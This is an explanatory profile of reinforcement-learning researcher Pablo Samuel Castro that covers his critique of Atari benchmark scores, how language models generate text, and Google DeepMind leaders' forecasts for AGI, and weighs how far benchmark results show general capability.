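# Pablo Samuel Castro on AGI claims and the evidence for AI capability

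## Castro's work and public statements on AI

Pablo Samuel Castro is a computer scientist from Quito, Ecuador, who works in Montréal for Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. He studies reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For several years Castro has criticised how RL researchers claim progress. A typical paper reports a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare systems, and leaves readers to conclude that the new method is better in general. Castro argued against this practice in a blog post based on a 2024 talk and again in a 2025 paper. Both deal mainly with agents that play old video games. Castro has said less about language models and very little about general intelligence.

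A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions and do tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but usage varies a good deal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give one common definition, an AI that can do everything a human can do, and then ask whether humans are themselves general. A forecast that AGI is close therefore means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

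An anthropomorphic description uses words for human mental life, such as "understands" or "wants", to describe a machine. This can be shorthand that misleads nobody, but sometimes it implies something about what goes on inside the machine that the evidence may not support.

### Career

Castro moved to Montréal after high school to study at McGill University. He took a doctorate there in reinforcement learning with Doina Precup and Prakash Panangaden, according to *Pablo Samuel Castro*, a biography from Mila, the Québec AI institute where he is an industry member. With Precup, he studied when an agent can reuse in one setting what it learned in another, a problem that runs through much of his later writing. They measured how alike two situations are using bisimulation, which counts situations as close if the same actions earn similar rewards in both and lead to situations that are themselves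 close. In 2021 Castro and several co-authors published a variant that compares the best actions in each situation instead of the rewards. It guarantees a limit on how far the reused behaviour can fall short of the best possible behaviour.

Castro has worked at Google for more than eleven years. The episode description in Data Stand-Up!'s *Pablo Samuel Castro* (2022) mentions his earlier work there on large-scale machine learning for the Ads and Chrome teams. He then joined Google Brain, a research group that later became part of Google DeepMind. He is also an adjunct professor of computer science at Université de Montréal, and he campaigns for more Latin American researchers in the field.

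Other RL researchers may know Castro for Dopamine, a framework for RL experiments that he and four colleagues described in 2018. He is its main author, according to notes for the podcast TalkRL in Podchaser's *Pablo Samuel Castro*. Such a framework passes the learning agent's actions to the game, returns the screen and the reward, and sets options that a researcher may never look at. Maintaining it for years would teach anyone how much a published score can depend on those options, and it seems fairly safe to infer that this experience informed Castro's criticism. The options are a main subject of *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025), and he ran its experiments on Dopamine.

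Castro has also used RL successfully outside games. In 2020, he and colleagues worked with the company Loon, using RL to steer stratospheric balloons meant to bring internet access to poorly connected areas.

Castro is also an active musician, and around 2019 he was working on Lyric AI, a project to build an assistant that helps songwriters write original lyrics. He discussed the project and the evolution of language models in TWIML AI's podcast interview *Music & AI Plus A Geometric Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, which followed a meeting at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2019. He was thus working with language models about three years before ChatGPT, with the modest aim of helping musicians write their own songs. A related project from 2020 turned sound into pictures. It used a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present in a recording at each moment,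 to trace a path through the space of images that an image generator can produce.

### How Castro explains language models

Castro's most direct public explanation of language models is a Spanish-language introduction to Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs. He gave it in Quito at an event of RIIAA, an organisation that brings together AI researchers, companies and officials in Latin America. The blog post with the course materials is undated, but its place among Castro's other posts suggests the second half of 2022. The materials include a notebook on bigrams, a notebook on LSTMs (an older type of network) and then guides to the Transformer. They appear to progress from the simplest way of generating text to the current one.

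A bigram is a pair of neighbouring words, and a bigram model can be built by hand. Take a text of nine words: "the dog saw the cat and the dog ran". First count which word follows which. Then divide each count by the total for the first word of the pair, which turns the counts into probabilities:

| Current word | Next word | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | dog | 2 | 2/3 |
| the | cat | 1 | 1/3 |
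| dog | saw | 1 | 1/2 |
| dog | ran | 1 | 1/2 |
| saw | the | 1 | 1 |
| cat | and | 1 | 1 |
| and | the | 1 | 1 |

The model generates text by starting with "the" and drawing the next word at random, with "dog" twice as likely as "cat". It then draws a word to follow that one, and continues until it reaches "ran", which has no successor in this text. One possible result is "the dog saw the dog ran", which has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/2, or one in nine, given the starting word. The sentence doesn't appear in the original text, so the model has produced something new. It is also ungrammatical, because each draw depends only on the word before it. When the model chooses a word to follow the second "dog", it doesn't take into account that the sentence already has a verb.

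The later designs in Castro's sequence address this weakness. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and updates a set of numbers after each one, so that earlier words can still affect a later prediction. Because this set has a fixed size, details from far back tend to be lost. A Transformer generating text instead computes, at each position, how much weight to give every earlier position within its length limit, and combines information from all of them. As in the nine-word example, the model produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, a program picks one and adds it to the end, and the calculation runs again.

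Teachers elsewhere use the same starting point. *Introducción al Procesamiento de Lenguaje Natural*, a set of Uruguayan university slides by Grupo de PLN - InCo, gives the example of a phone completing the phrase "debido a las copiosas" ("because of the heavy"). Rain gets a probability of 0.8, snowfall 0.05 and "tree" almost zero. The slides then explain that LLMs also predict the next word.

That is true, but it is easy to read too much into it. A bigram table can only look up word pairs that somebody has counted, whereas an LLM has to produce probabilities for long passages that have never occurred before. The phrase "predicts the next word" doesn't specify how the LLM computes them. And once developers have trained a model with RL to give correct or helpful answers, its probabilities no longer simply reflect how often words follow one another in ordinary text.

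Castro's post doesn't use mental terms such as "understands" or "thinks" for the models. He calls the Transformer the architecture behind advances such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and recommends one free model as much better than another. But the post is only a few lines and a list of links, and a teacher might begin with counting simply because it is easy to teach, so the post is weak evidence of any position on machine minds.

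### Statements on general intelligence

Castro has accounts on X and Bluesky, but searches found no accessible posts there about AGI or human-like descriptions of LLMs. The remaining sources are a few interviews, blog posts and papers, and none contains a forecast of when AGI might arrive.

The interviews are mostly about RL and music, and AGI is not an advertised topic of any of them. At the end of 2020, Castro reviewed the year's research for TWIML AI's *AI Rewind 2020* (2020) under three themes: how agents represent their surroundings, how to understand and evaluate deep RL, and RL in the real world. He was therefore interested in evaluation well before the Atari post. His February 2022 conversation with Data Stand-Up! was billed as covering RL and machine learning for music. An undated interview, LatinX in AI's *Fundamental Reinforcement Learning, conoce el trabajo de Pablo Samuel Castro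 (Google Brain)*, has much the same focus.

Castro came closest to a statement on general intelligence in a blog post about crosswords, apparently from 2022 or earlier. He had taken up the *New York Times* puzzles at a friend's urging and become obsessed with them. He suggested, with a question mark in the title, that crosswords might serve as a challenge for general intelligence, and called them "a fantastic mechanism for testing generally capable problem-solving". The idea has some appeal because a clue can require trivia, a pun or a guess at the setter's theme, and each answer has to fit the letters of the words that cross it.

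The result of the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament counts against Castro's suggestion. A computer system beat more than a thousand competitors, as its developers recount in AIhub's *The Berkeley Crossword Solver* (2022). It solved all seven puzzles in under a minute and missed three letters. The system was built for crosswords, and joined a question-answering program to the search procedure of an older crossword solver, Dr. Fill, which had placed 141st out of 650 in its first tournament in 2012. Its developers still listed difficult themes and more complex wordplay as unsolved, so a harder crossword test was possible. Even so, a system can evidently top the tournament rankings without being general in any ordinary sense. Castro later made a similar complaint about Atari scores.

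The Atari post, based on a talk at a 2024 workshop of the ICML machine learning conference, ends by referring to "our mission to develop more generally capable agents", so Castro does regard generality as a goal. But "more generally capable" is a matter of degree, and a researcher can pursue it while holding any view about whether AGI is two years away, fifty years away, or a badly formed idea. The 2025 paper turns to LLMs only near its end, where Castro warns that concentrating research on them takes effort away from other work, but he does not set a limit on what the models might eventually do.

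Castro's publications, as listed by Mila, also include Agentick, a benchmark of 37 tasks on which RL agents, LLMs and people can all be scored. He and his co-authors tested 27 set-ups over more than 90,000 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came first overall with 0.309, on a scale set by reference solutions, while PPO, a standard RL method, did best on planning and on tasks with several agents. They present the benchmark as a step toward "general autonomous agents" and see plenty of room for improvement in every approach. GPT-5 mini was a small model even when OpenAI released it in 2025, so its score is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The difference in which tasks GPT-5 mini and PPO did best on is more interesting, since a single overall ranking would have hidden it.

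### Mental words for machines

Castro has published no rule on anthropomorphic language, so the only evidence of his view is how he writes. That evidence needs careful interpretation, because the field's technical vocabulary is full of mental words. Agents "learn", LSTMs have "memory" and Transformers use "attention". Anyone writing about these systems will use such terms, whatever they believe about machine minds.

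In the 2025 paper, which he wrote alone, Castro uses mental words narrowly. He writes that an agent "sees no difference" between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1000, meaning that it receives the same number for both, because standard Atari software cuts every reward above 1 down to 1. When he calls for "understanding" in the same paper, he means understanding by researchers, who in his view know too little about why their agents behave as they do.

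He has used looser language elsewhere. A 2020 blog post on *Agence*, an interactive film for which he helped to train RL agents, lists the director, the viewer and the "intelligent agents" as the film's three authors. Some of those agents could run on hand-written scripts instead of learned behaviour. People talk this way when they present a film, and it would be unfair to treat the wording as a considered claim about machine minds.

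Castro's co-authored papers on LLMs seem to go further, since several use "reasoning" without a hedge. One, on models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, opens by calling reasoning "a central capability in large language models". The rest of the paper is about the models' internal mechanics. In many of the models studied, each layer in the loop settles toward its own fixed point, a state that further passes barely change, and the model's attention pattern stops changing too.

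GlyphBench gives language models more than 360 game-like tasks drawn as grids of text characters. Castro and his co-authors used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 of these tasks, then tested it on separate reasoning problems. It answered 63.48% correctly and beat versions trained on mathematics or on code. They describe the result as "reasoning gains from gameplay". Here "reasoning" means accuracy on a set of problems, and the gain is real whether or not the model reasons as a person does. Because Castro shares the wording with several co-authors, it shows what he is willing to publish but is weaker evidence of the words he would choose alone.

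## Why Castro distrusts benchmark scores as proof of ability

In his blog post on Atari research, Castro complains that readers learn little from a higher benchmark score about why a method did better or whether it would do better elsewhere. In the 2025 paper, he argues that researchers should stop focusing only on what agents can achieve and put more effort into explaining how agents learn. He also wants researchers to state much more precisely how a benchmark corresponds to the mathematical problem their algorithm addresses.

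Both pieces defend the benchmark itself. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) gives agents access to around 60 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The games vary widely in difficulty and in how often they give a reward. Professional designers made them for people to enjoy, so RL researchers could not tailor them to their own methods. Agents now play most of them at superhuman level, and Castro reports that some reviewers reject Atari papers because they consider Atari solved.

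Castro answers that researchers want methods that also work on real problems, so playing Atari well isn't enough. The record on real problems is less impressive. He lists ten practical uses of RL, including matching Lyft drivers with riders and managing Amazon's stock, and notes that most if not all of them needed a team of RL experts. If rising scores meant that methods carried over easily, companies would need fewer experts.

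### The human-normalised score

A point in Pong is not worth the same as a point in Ms. Pac-Man, so researchers convert raw scores to a common scale:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 and the human scores 1. Castro explains in a footnote that the "human" is the test player Mnih and colleagues employed for their 2015 paper on DQN, the agent that first combined RL with deep neural networks to play many Atari games well. An earlier paper that Castro co-wrote, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), called this player an average human. A score of 1.2 means that the agent beat one tester at one game. It doesn't show how the agent would compare with an expert or a beginner.

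Averaging over games causes a further problem. Here is an invented example with two agents and three games:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Mean | Mean without game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| Agent B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Agent A loses to the human on two games out of three, but its average of 1.3 makes it look superhuman. Agent B never beats the human but comes close on every game. If the researchers leave out game 1, perhaps to save computing time, B easily outscores A.

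Castro saw something similar when he compared two real agents, DQN and Rainbow, over several different subsets of games. Rainbow, from 2018, adds six later improvements to DQN. He ran each agent five times per game, and the ranking could change dramatically with the subset. His plots in the blog post still show a clear overall improvement from DQN to Rainbow, but when a paper reports on only a handful of games, its result may be due to which games were chosen.

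Agarwal and colleagues had already proposed a partial remedy, the interquartile mean (IQM). Researchers pool the scores of the runs from all games, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest, so one very high-scoring game can't dominate the result. To see how much luck affects a typical comparison, they also trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games and then drew small samples of those runs, since most papers at the time reported only three or five. The median scores varied so much that a reliable comparison would have needed about 50 to 100 runs, which few laboratories can afford. The IQM needs fewer runs, but it is still one number, and when they re-ranked well-known agents by mean, median and IQM, the order changed with the measure.

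### How retuning changed a result

Castro's favourite cautionary example is Rainbow. Its developers chose its settings for the usual training length of 200 million frames, more than five weeks of continuous play. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) studied what an agent could learn from about two hours of play. Their agent, SimPLe, learns to predict the next frame and then practises on its own predictions. It takes about 15 million simulated steps and roughly 100,000 real ones. On more than half of the 26 games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much real play to match SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as much.

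Kaiser and colleagues ran Rainbow, the competing method, on Dopamine and thanked Castro for his help with it. They spent considerable time tuning Rainbow, but they tuned it for runs of a million steps, ten times as long as those in the actual comparison.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, adjusted it for the short contest and left the algorithm alone. Rainbow now drew a batch of stored experience to learn from after every step instead of every fourth. It used the rewards from the next 20 steps, up from 3, to estimate the value of an action. And it started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. With these changes its median score ended roughly 25% above SimPLe's, and it did better on 17 of the 26 games. Researchers now call this version DER, for Data-Efficient Rainbow.

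Castro slightly overstates the result when he writes that the retuned Rainbow was "significantly stronger". The comparison used the first preprint of SimPLe. Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe and reported a tie with the retuned Rainbow (DER), at 13 games each. Kacper Kielak retuned Rainbow separately and found the same even split in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020), although SimPLe took more than three weeks to train.

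In *CURL* (2020), the winner depends on the kind of average, much as in the invented example. SimPLe leads DER on the mean, with 44.3% of the human score against 28.5%, but trails on the median, with 14.4% against 16.1%. Retuning therefore wiped out a large advantage, but whether it put DER ahead depends on the version and the measure. Either way, Castro's advice to retune an old method on a new benchmark before claiming to beat it still holds.

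### Which settings carry over

Van Hasselt and colleagues changed hyper-parameters, which are settings that the researcher chooses and the agent does not learn. If good values carried over from one problem to another, researchers could tune an agent once and reuse it. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, including Castro, tested whether they do in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024). They varied 12 hyper-parameters on two agents, DER and another descendant of DQN called DrQ(ε), across 26 games. They used two training lengths, 100,000 and ten million agent steps, and five random seeds for each combination, for a total of about 108,000 training runs.

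To make sense of so many results, they ranked the values of each hyper-parameter by final score and measured how far the ranks moved when something else changed. For a hyper-parameter H with |H| possible values, their consistency score is:

THC(H) = average over all values h of [highest rank of h − lowest rank of h] / (|H| − 1)

Suppose that three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another. The ranks move by 2, 0 and 2 places. Dividing by 2 gives 1, 0 and 1, which average to a score of 0.67. An unchanged order would score 0. Values with overlapping results share an averaged rank, so noise alone is less likely to look like a reversal.

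| What changed | Did the best settings carry over? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Mostly | All scores were below 0.5 |
| The amount of training | Mostly not | The best values of Adam's ε changed places |
| The game | No | Batch sizes ranked in opposite orders in Kangaroo and Gopher |

The result for Adam's ε surprised the researchers because this tiny constant is mainly there to prevent numerical errors. The good result across agents is weaker than it looks, since DER and DrQ(ε) are closely related and a very different agent might need very different settings. The score is also based on places in a ranking, so it does not measure how many points an agent would lose from a poor choice.

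The failure of settings to transfer across games matters most for benchmark claims. Researchers commonly tune on three to five games and then report results for the whole suite. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single set of settings will perform well on every game. A published average therefore partly measures how well the chosen settings happen to suit the games in the test.

### What the agent can see

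Castro's other main argument is about the gap between RL theory and the software. Theorists usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for the starting state, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. The important assumption is that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so an agent that knows the state doesn't need to remember the past.

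An Atari game's state includes information in the console's memory that a single screen doesn't show. One picture of Pong, for example, doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Kaiser and colleagues give a subtler example from Kung Fu Master. After the player defeats a group of opponents, the screen always looks the same, but the game may send in different opponents next.

Standard software hides part of this problem. Frame skipping repeats each of the agent's actions for several frames, usually four. Frame stacking gives the agent the last few observations together, again usually four, so the agent works from about a quarter of a second of play. Castro varied both settings for DQN on five games and found that they could change its scores a great deal. The stacking result is clearer evidence because skipping also changes how often the agent can act. If a single screen were the full state,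 adding older screens should make little difference.

For this reason Castro treats the ALE as partially observable. The emulator has a true state, but the agent observes it only incompletely, and stacking frames is a rough way to recover some of what is missing. The usual clipping of rewards also hides information. Partial observability affects what a researcher can conclude, because a guarantee that assumes full knowledge of the state doesn't automatically apply to an agent that sees four recent frames.

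Other options change the task itself. Many games give the player several lives. By default, CleanRL and StableBaselines3 end the training episode whenever the agent loses a life, so nothing after that point counts towards the value of its earlier actions, while Dopamine and Gymnasium continue until the game is over. Castro found that this choice, too, can have a large effect on DQN's scores. Two laboratories using different software could both report results for "DQN on Breakout" with default settings, but have trained their agents on different problems.

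### Castro's recommendations

Three of Castro's six recommendations are for fuller reporting. He says researchers should explain how the software implements the formal problem, how long they trained the agent and why that length suits their question, and what discount factor they used, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Agents usually learn with discounted rewards, but papers report the undiscounted total, so the published score is not quite what the agent was trained to maximise. Castro accepts that training discounts may differ, provided that every method in a comparison is evaluated with the same one.

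Castro also says that researchers should ideally tune on one group of games and compare methods only on another. They should focus less on the combined score and more on individual games, asking where a method helps, where it hurts, and whether the pattern holds when the settings change. Finally, he prefers benchmarks that researchers understand well, that contain varied tasks, that were not designed around a favoured method, and that others can extend.

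Most of this is easy, since listing settings takes almost no work. Separate tuning games are harder to arrange when computing time is short, and game-by-game analysis takes up pages that authors may prefer to give to a new method. Agarwal and colleagues had acknowledged that researchers have an incentive to avoid more rigorous evaluation, because it usually leads to more modest claims.

### Do higher scores still show progress?

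Castro largely accepts that scores have gone up because the agents have got better. He calls aggregate results useful as concise summaries, and he has helped to produce some striking ones. He co-authored *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), whose subtitle is "Human-level Atari with human-level efficiency".

Their agent, BBF, learns each game from 111 minutes of play, close to the two hours of practice that the human tester had. It uses a much larger network than earlier agents of its kind and makes eight learning updates for every step of play. It also partly resets the network at intervals, so that early experience does not dominate. Over 26 games, with 50 runs per game, its IQM was 1.045. The human-level claim rests on that figure being above 1. Other summaries of the same results look rather different, as a comparison with EfficientZero, an earlier agent,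 makes clear:

| Measure over 26 games | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| IQM | 1.020 | 1.045 |
| Mean | 1.945 | 2.247 |
| Median | 1.116 | 0.917 |
| Games won against the human | 14 | 12 |

BBF beat the tester on fewer than half of the games. By the formula above, it scored about 12.8 on Breakout, 0.03 on Seaquest and almost exactly 0 on Private Eye. The IQM discards most of these extremes, so the huge Breakout score doesn't inflate it, but it also leaves out games that the agent barely learned to play. "Human-level" is a defensible label for the middle of the distribution, but it would badly mislead a reader about Private Eye if they took it to mean that BBF plays Atari about as well as a person.

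Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that the IQM is an aggregate, and that no agent had reached human level on all 26 games without far more than two hours of play. They also did several things that Castro later recommended. They removed BBF's components one at a time to see which mattered, and found that most of them helped even more on 29 games outside the original set. They trained the agent for longer without changing its settings, and it kept improving. Its score across all 55 games was lower because the extra games are harder, but it roughly matched DQN on both the original and the extra games while using about one five-hundredth of the training data. That is real progress, and the results on the extra games are much better evidence for it than the score of 1.045.

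Even a high score on a single game can mislead, according to research from outside Castro's circle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained Atari agents on altered versions of their games, most of them easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. About 130 people each played one game, first the original and then an altered version. People improved on 13 of the 15 games, while the agents mostly got worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 games.

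In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can play well by following the paddle instead of the ball. Blüml and colleagues removed that cue by freezing the opponent while the ball was travelling towards the agent. No score on the original game could have revealed the shortcut, which is a good argument for Castro's wish to know why agents behave as they do.

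The study's title is broader than its evidence. Blüml and colleagues define intelligence, for their purposes, as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks of this kind, and people had 15 minutes to adjust to the new version. IMPALA's average across the wider set of altered games also stayed above human level, despite its losses. IMPALA has a more complex network than the other standard agents in the study, and BBF uses a wider version of that network. Blüml and colleagues did not test BBF, so it may or may not share the weakness.

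## The focus on language models and the AGI forecasts of Google DeepMind's leaders

Towards the end of his 2025 paper, Castro responds to the objection that video games may seem irrelevant to research now that millions of people use AI, mostly because of LLMs. He replies that LLMs owe their success to decades of academic work that was not aimed at them. When researchers crowd into one area, he argues, they give up "potential, and unanticipated, breakthroughs" elsewhere. He applies this argument to both LLMs and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer.

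### How much breadth is worth

Castro is right about the history. Research on game-playing agents did end up in chatbots, and RLHF is a good example. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the modern method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used it to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a much stronger model, *GPT-6 Astra*, still lists reinforcement learning among the big bets behind it.

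But that doesn't show how much breadth is worth now. Past successes are also a biased sample, since people remember the lines of research that paid off and forget the rest. Someone deciding where the next researcher should go needs to know what one more person would add in each area. Here is an invented example. Suppose that 900 people work on LLMs and 100 on everything else, and that each newcomer to an area adds a little less than the one before:

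value of an area = a × √n

value of one more researcher ≈ a / (2√n)

Here n is the number of people in the area and a is how promising it is. One more person adds a/60 to LLM research and a/20 to the rest. If the two areas were equally promising, the newcomer would achieve three times as much outside LLM research as in it. If LLMs were three times as promising, the split would be exactly right, and if they were ten times as promising, even more people should move to LLMs. Castro's argument depends on this ratio, but he doesn't estimate it. If breakthroughs are unanticipated, perhaps nobody can estimate it, which is a reason to keep some variety but doesn't determine how much.

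LLMs have also begun to produce results in other fields, such as the mathematical results of late 2026, so money spent on them supports some breadth of research. Castro could fairly answer that mathematicians had already posed those problems, and that he is worried about ideas nobody is looking for yet.

In 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles, argued that the emphasis on LLMs had set AGI back by five to ten years, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. That is a much stronger claim than Castro's, and it looks much less plausible now. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's own test. And if AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, a delay of five to ten years would mean that it could have arrived between 2018 and 2024, which is hard to believe.

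### What the leaders expect

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a long safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. By AGI it means a system at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It describes the timing as very uncertain but calls arrival by 2030 plausible. That modest claim is enough for the paper's purpose, because a company should prepare for a dangerous technology even if it will probably arrive later.

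Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, went further in October 2026, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

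The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* that in April 2026 Hassabis thought AGI very likely within five years, and that two months later he said three to five. The middle of that range was mid-2030, and the middle of the October range is spring 2029, so he brought the date forward by more than a year. His earlier forecasts are less clear, because other outlets cite longer ranges from the start of 2026, as Kanchwala notes.

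澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs, as one basis for the new forecast. The company reported in February that its drug-design system was more than twice as accurate on the hardest cases as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's earlier protein model. That would be impressive, but a system built for drug design is weak evidence about general intelligence.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines AGI on a scale instead of by a single threshold. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg first gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In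 November 2026 he raised the figure to a provisional 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

| Source of the forecast | Date | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind safety paper | April 2025 | A match for 99% of skilled adults at non-physical tasks | Plausible by 2030 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
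| Legg | November 2026 | The cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |

Hassabis's and Legg's AGI forecasts look similar, but the two define AGI differently. Hassabis's AGI is close to what Legg calls full AGI. If Legg's earlier estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI still holds, he would expect full AGI in the early 2030s, several years later than Hassabis does.

The best reason to take these forecasts seriously is company leaders' recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts also expected too little. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. What they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six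 to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast slipped in the same proportion, AGI would arrive in two to nine years. However, forecasting AGI is harder than forecasting next year's models, and Hassabis runs a company that benefits when people believe him.

Hassabis has also criticised inflated claims. At the All-In Summit in September 2025, he called it "nonsense" to describe current models as "PhD intelligences", because they had some abilities at that level but not across the board. In another interview, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he described AI systems as "surprisingly weak and flawed" in some areas and said that AGI should perform consistently on all cognitive tasks. He also wanted it to invent hypotheses as well as prove existing ones, and asked whether a system that could play Go at world-champion level could also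 have invented the game. He then put AGI three to five years away, which the post describes as remarkable. His forecast is compatible with the weaknesses he described if the gaps are closing quickly, but that is a prediction about future progress.

### Castro's position in the company

Castro lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation on the 2025 paper, along with Université de Montréal and Mila. He thanks his former doctoral supervisor, Doina Precup, and other researchers, several of whom also work at Google DeepMind. He doesn't present the paper as the company's view. The affiliation shows only where he works, and the people who discussed the draft don't necessarily endorse it.

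Castro neither discusses his employer's AGI forecasts nor dissents from them. Hassabis and Legg appear only in the references, because they co-wrote the 2015 DQN paper. Castro treats DQN as the turning point in the adoption of RL, and he criticizes the habits that researchers formed afterwards. His recommendations are all compatible with expecting AGI by 2029.

The opportunity-cost argument comes closer to a disagreement, because Google DeepMind puts a great deal of effort into LLMs. But Castro addresses researchers in general and doesn't say how a company should divide its budget. His job is also slight evidence that the company still pays for other kinds of work.

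### Do benchmark scores predict wider ability?

Castro recalls that the Arcade Learning Environment, which uses Atari games, was introduced in 2013 as a way to evaluate "general, domain-independent AI technology". Few people would call today's superhuman Atari agents general. GPT-6 Astra is a far more capable system, but its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 raises the same question of whether success on a test of generality shows that a system is general.

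Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to answer this question by giving models its own staff's work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand his job over to AI, but it failed every task. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he called the usual approach of predicting automation from benchmarks "fundamentally flawed". In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) then expanded his experiment to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results against the standards Epoch expects of employees, so a score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task.

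They give three reasons benchmarks can mislead. Designers often build benchmarks to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models for the test.

Epoch also combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the scores of the two models that led the October round. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record for a newer one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the work tests in November with the newer models:

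| Model | Index | Average on Epoch's own work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

The two newest models roughly tie on the index but are 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks. OpenAI's model gained several index points between versions without improving its average on the tasks, while Anthropic's improved on both. The comparison between October and November is only rough, since the tasks may have changed, and Epoch is a single employer with unusual work. Still, the index would have been little help in choosing between the two newest models for this kind of work.

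None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, but the choice of tasks affects this result too. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always make the models look incapable of the job.

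Over longer periods, benchmark scores and AI performance on paid work have risen together. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best result rose from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Benchmarks therefore seem to be a fair guide to the direction of progress, but a poor guide to which of two closely matched models will do better at a given job, or to how close either is to doing it unaided.

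### Does the evidence from Atari carry over?

Castro thinks that careful, exploratory work on benchmarks will produce results "likely applicable and relevant" to LLMs. He doesn't test this, and all the experiments in the paper use DQN or Rainbow on Atari games.

Some of Castro's evidence probably doesn't carry over directly to LLMs. Researchers usually train an Atari agent from scratch on each game, so they end up with a separate network for every game. The finding that good settings for one game are often bad for another is about this kind of retraining. An LLM uses the same trained network to answer a question about tax law and one about a computer program, so it already has a breadth that those agents lacked. The finding might apply when developers use RL to train an LLM on many kinds of task at once, but someone would have to run the experiment. Repeating it thousands of times, as Castro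 and his colleagues did with small agents, would be far too expensive with the largest models.

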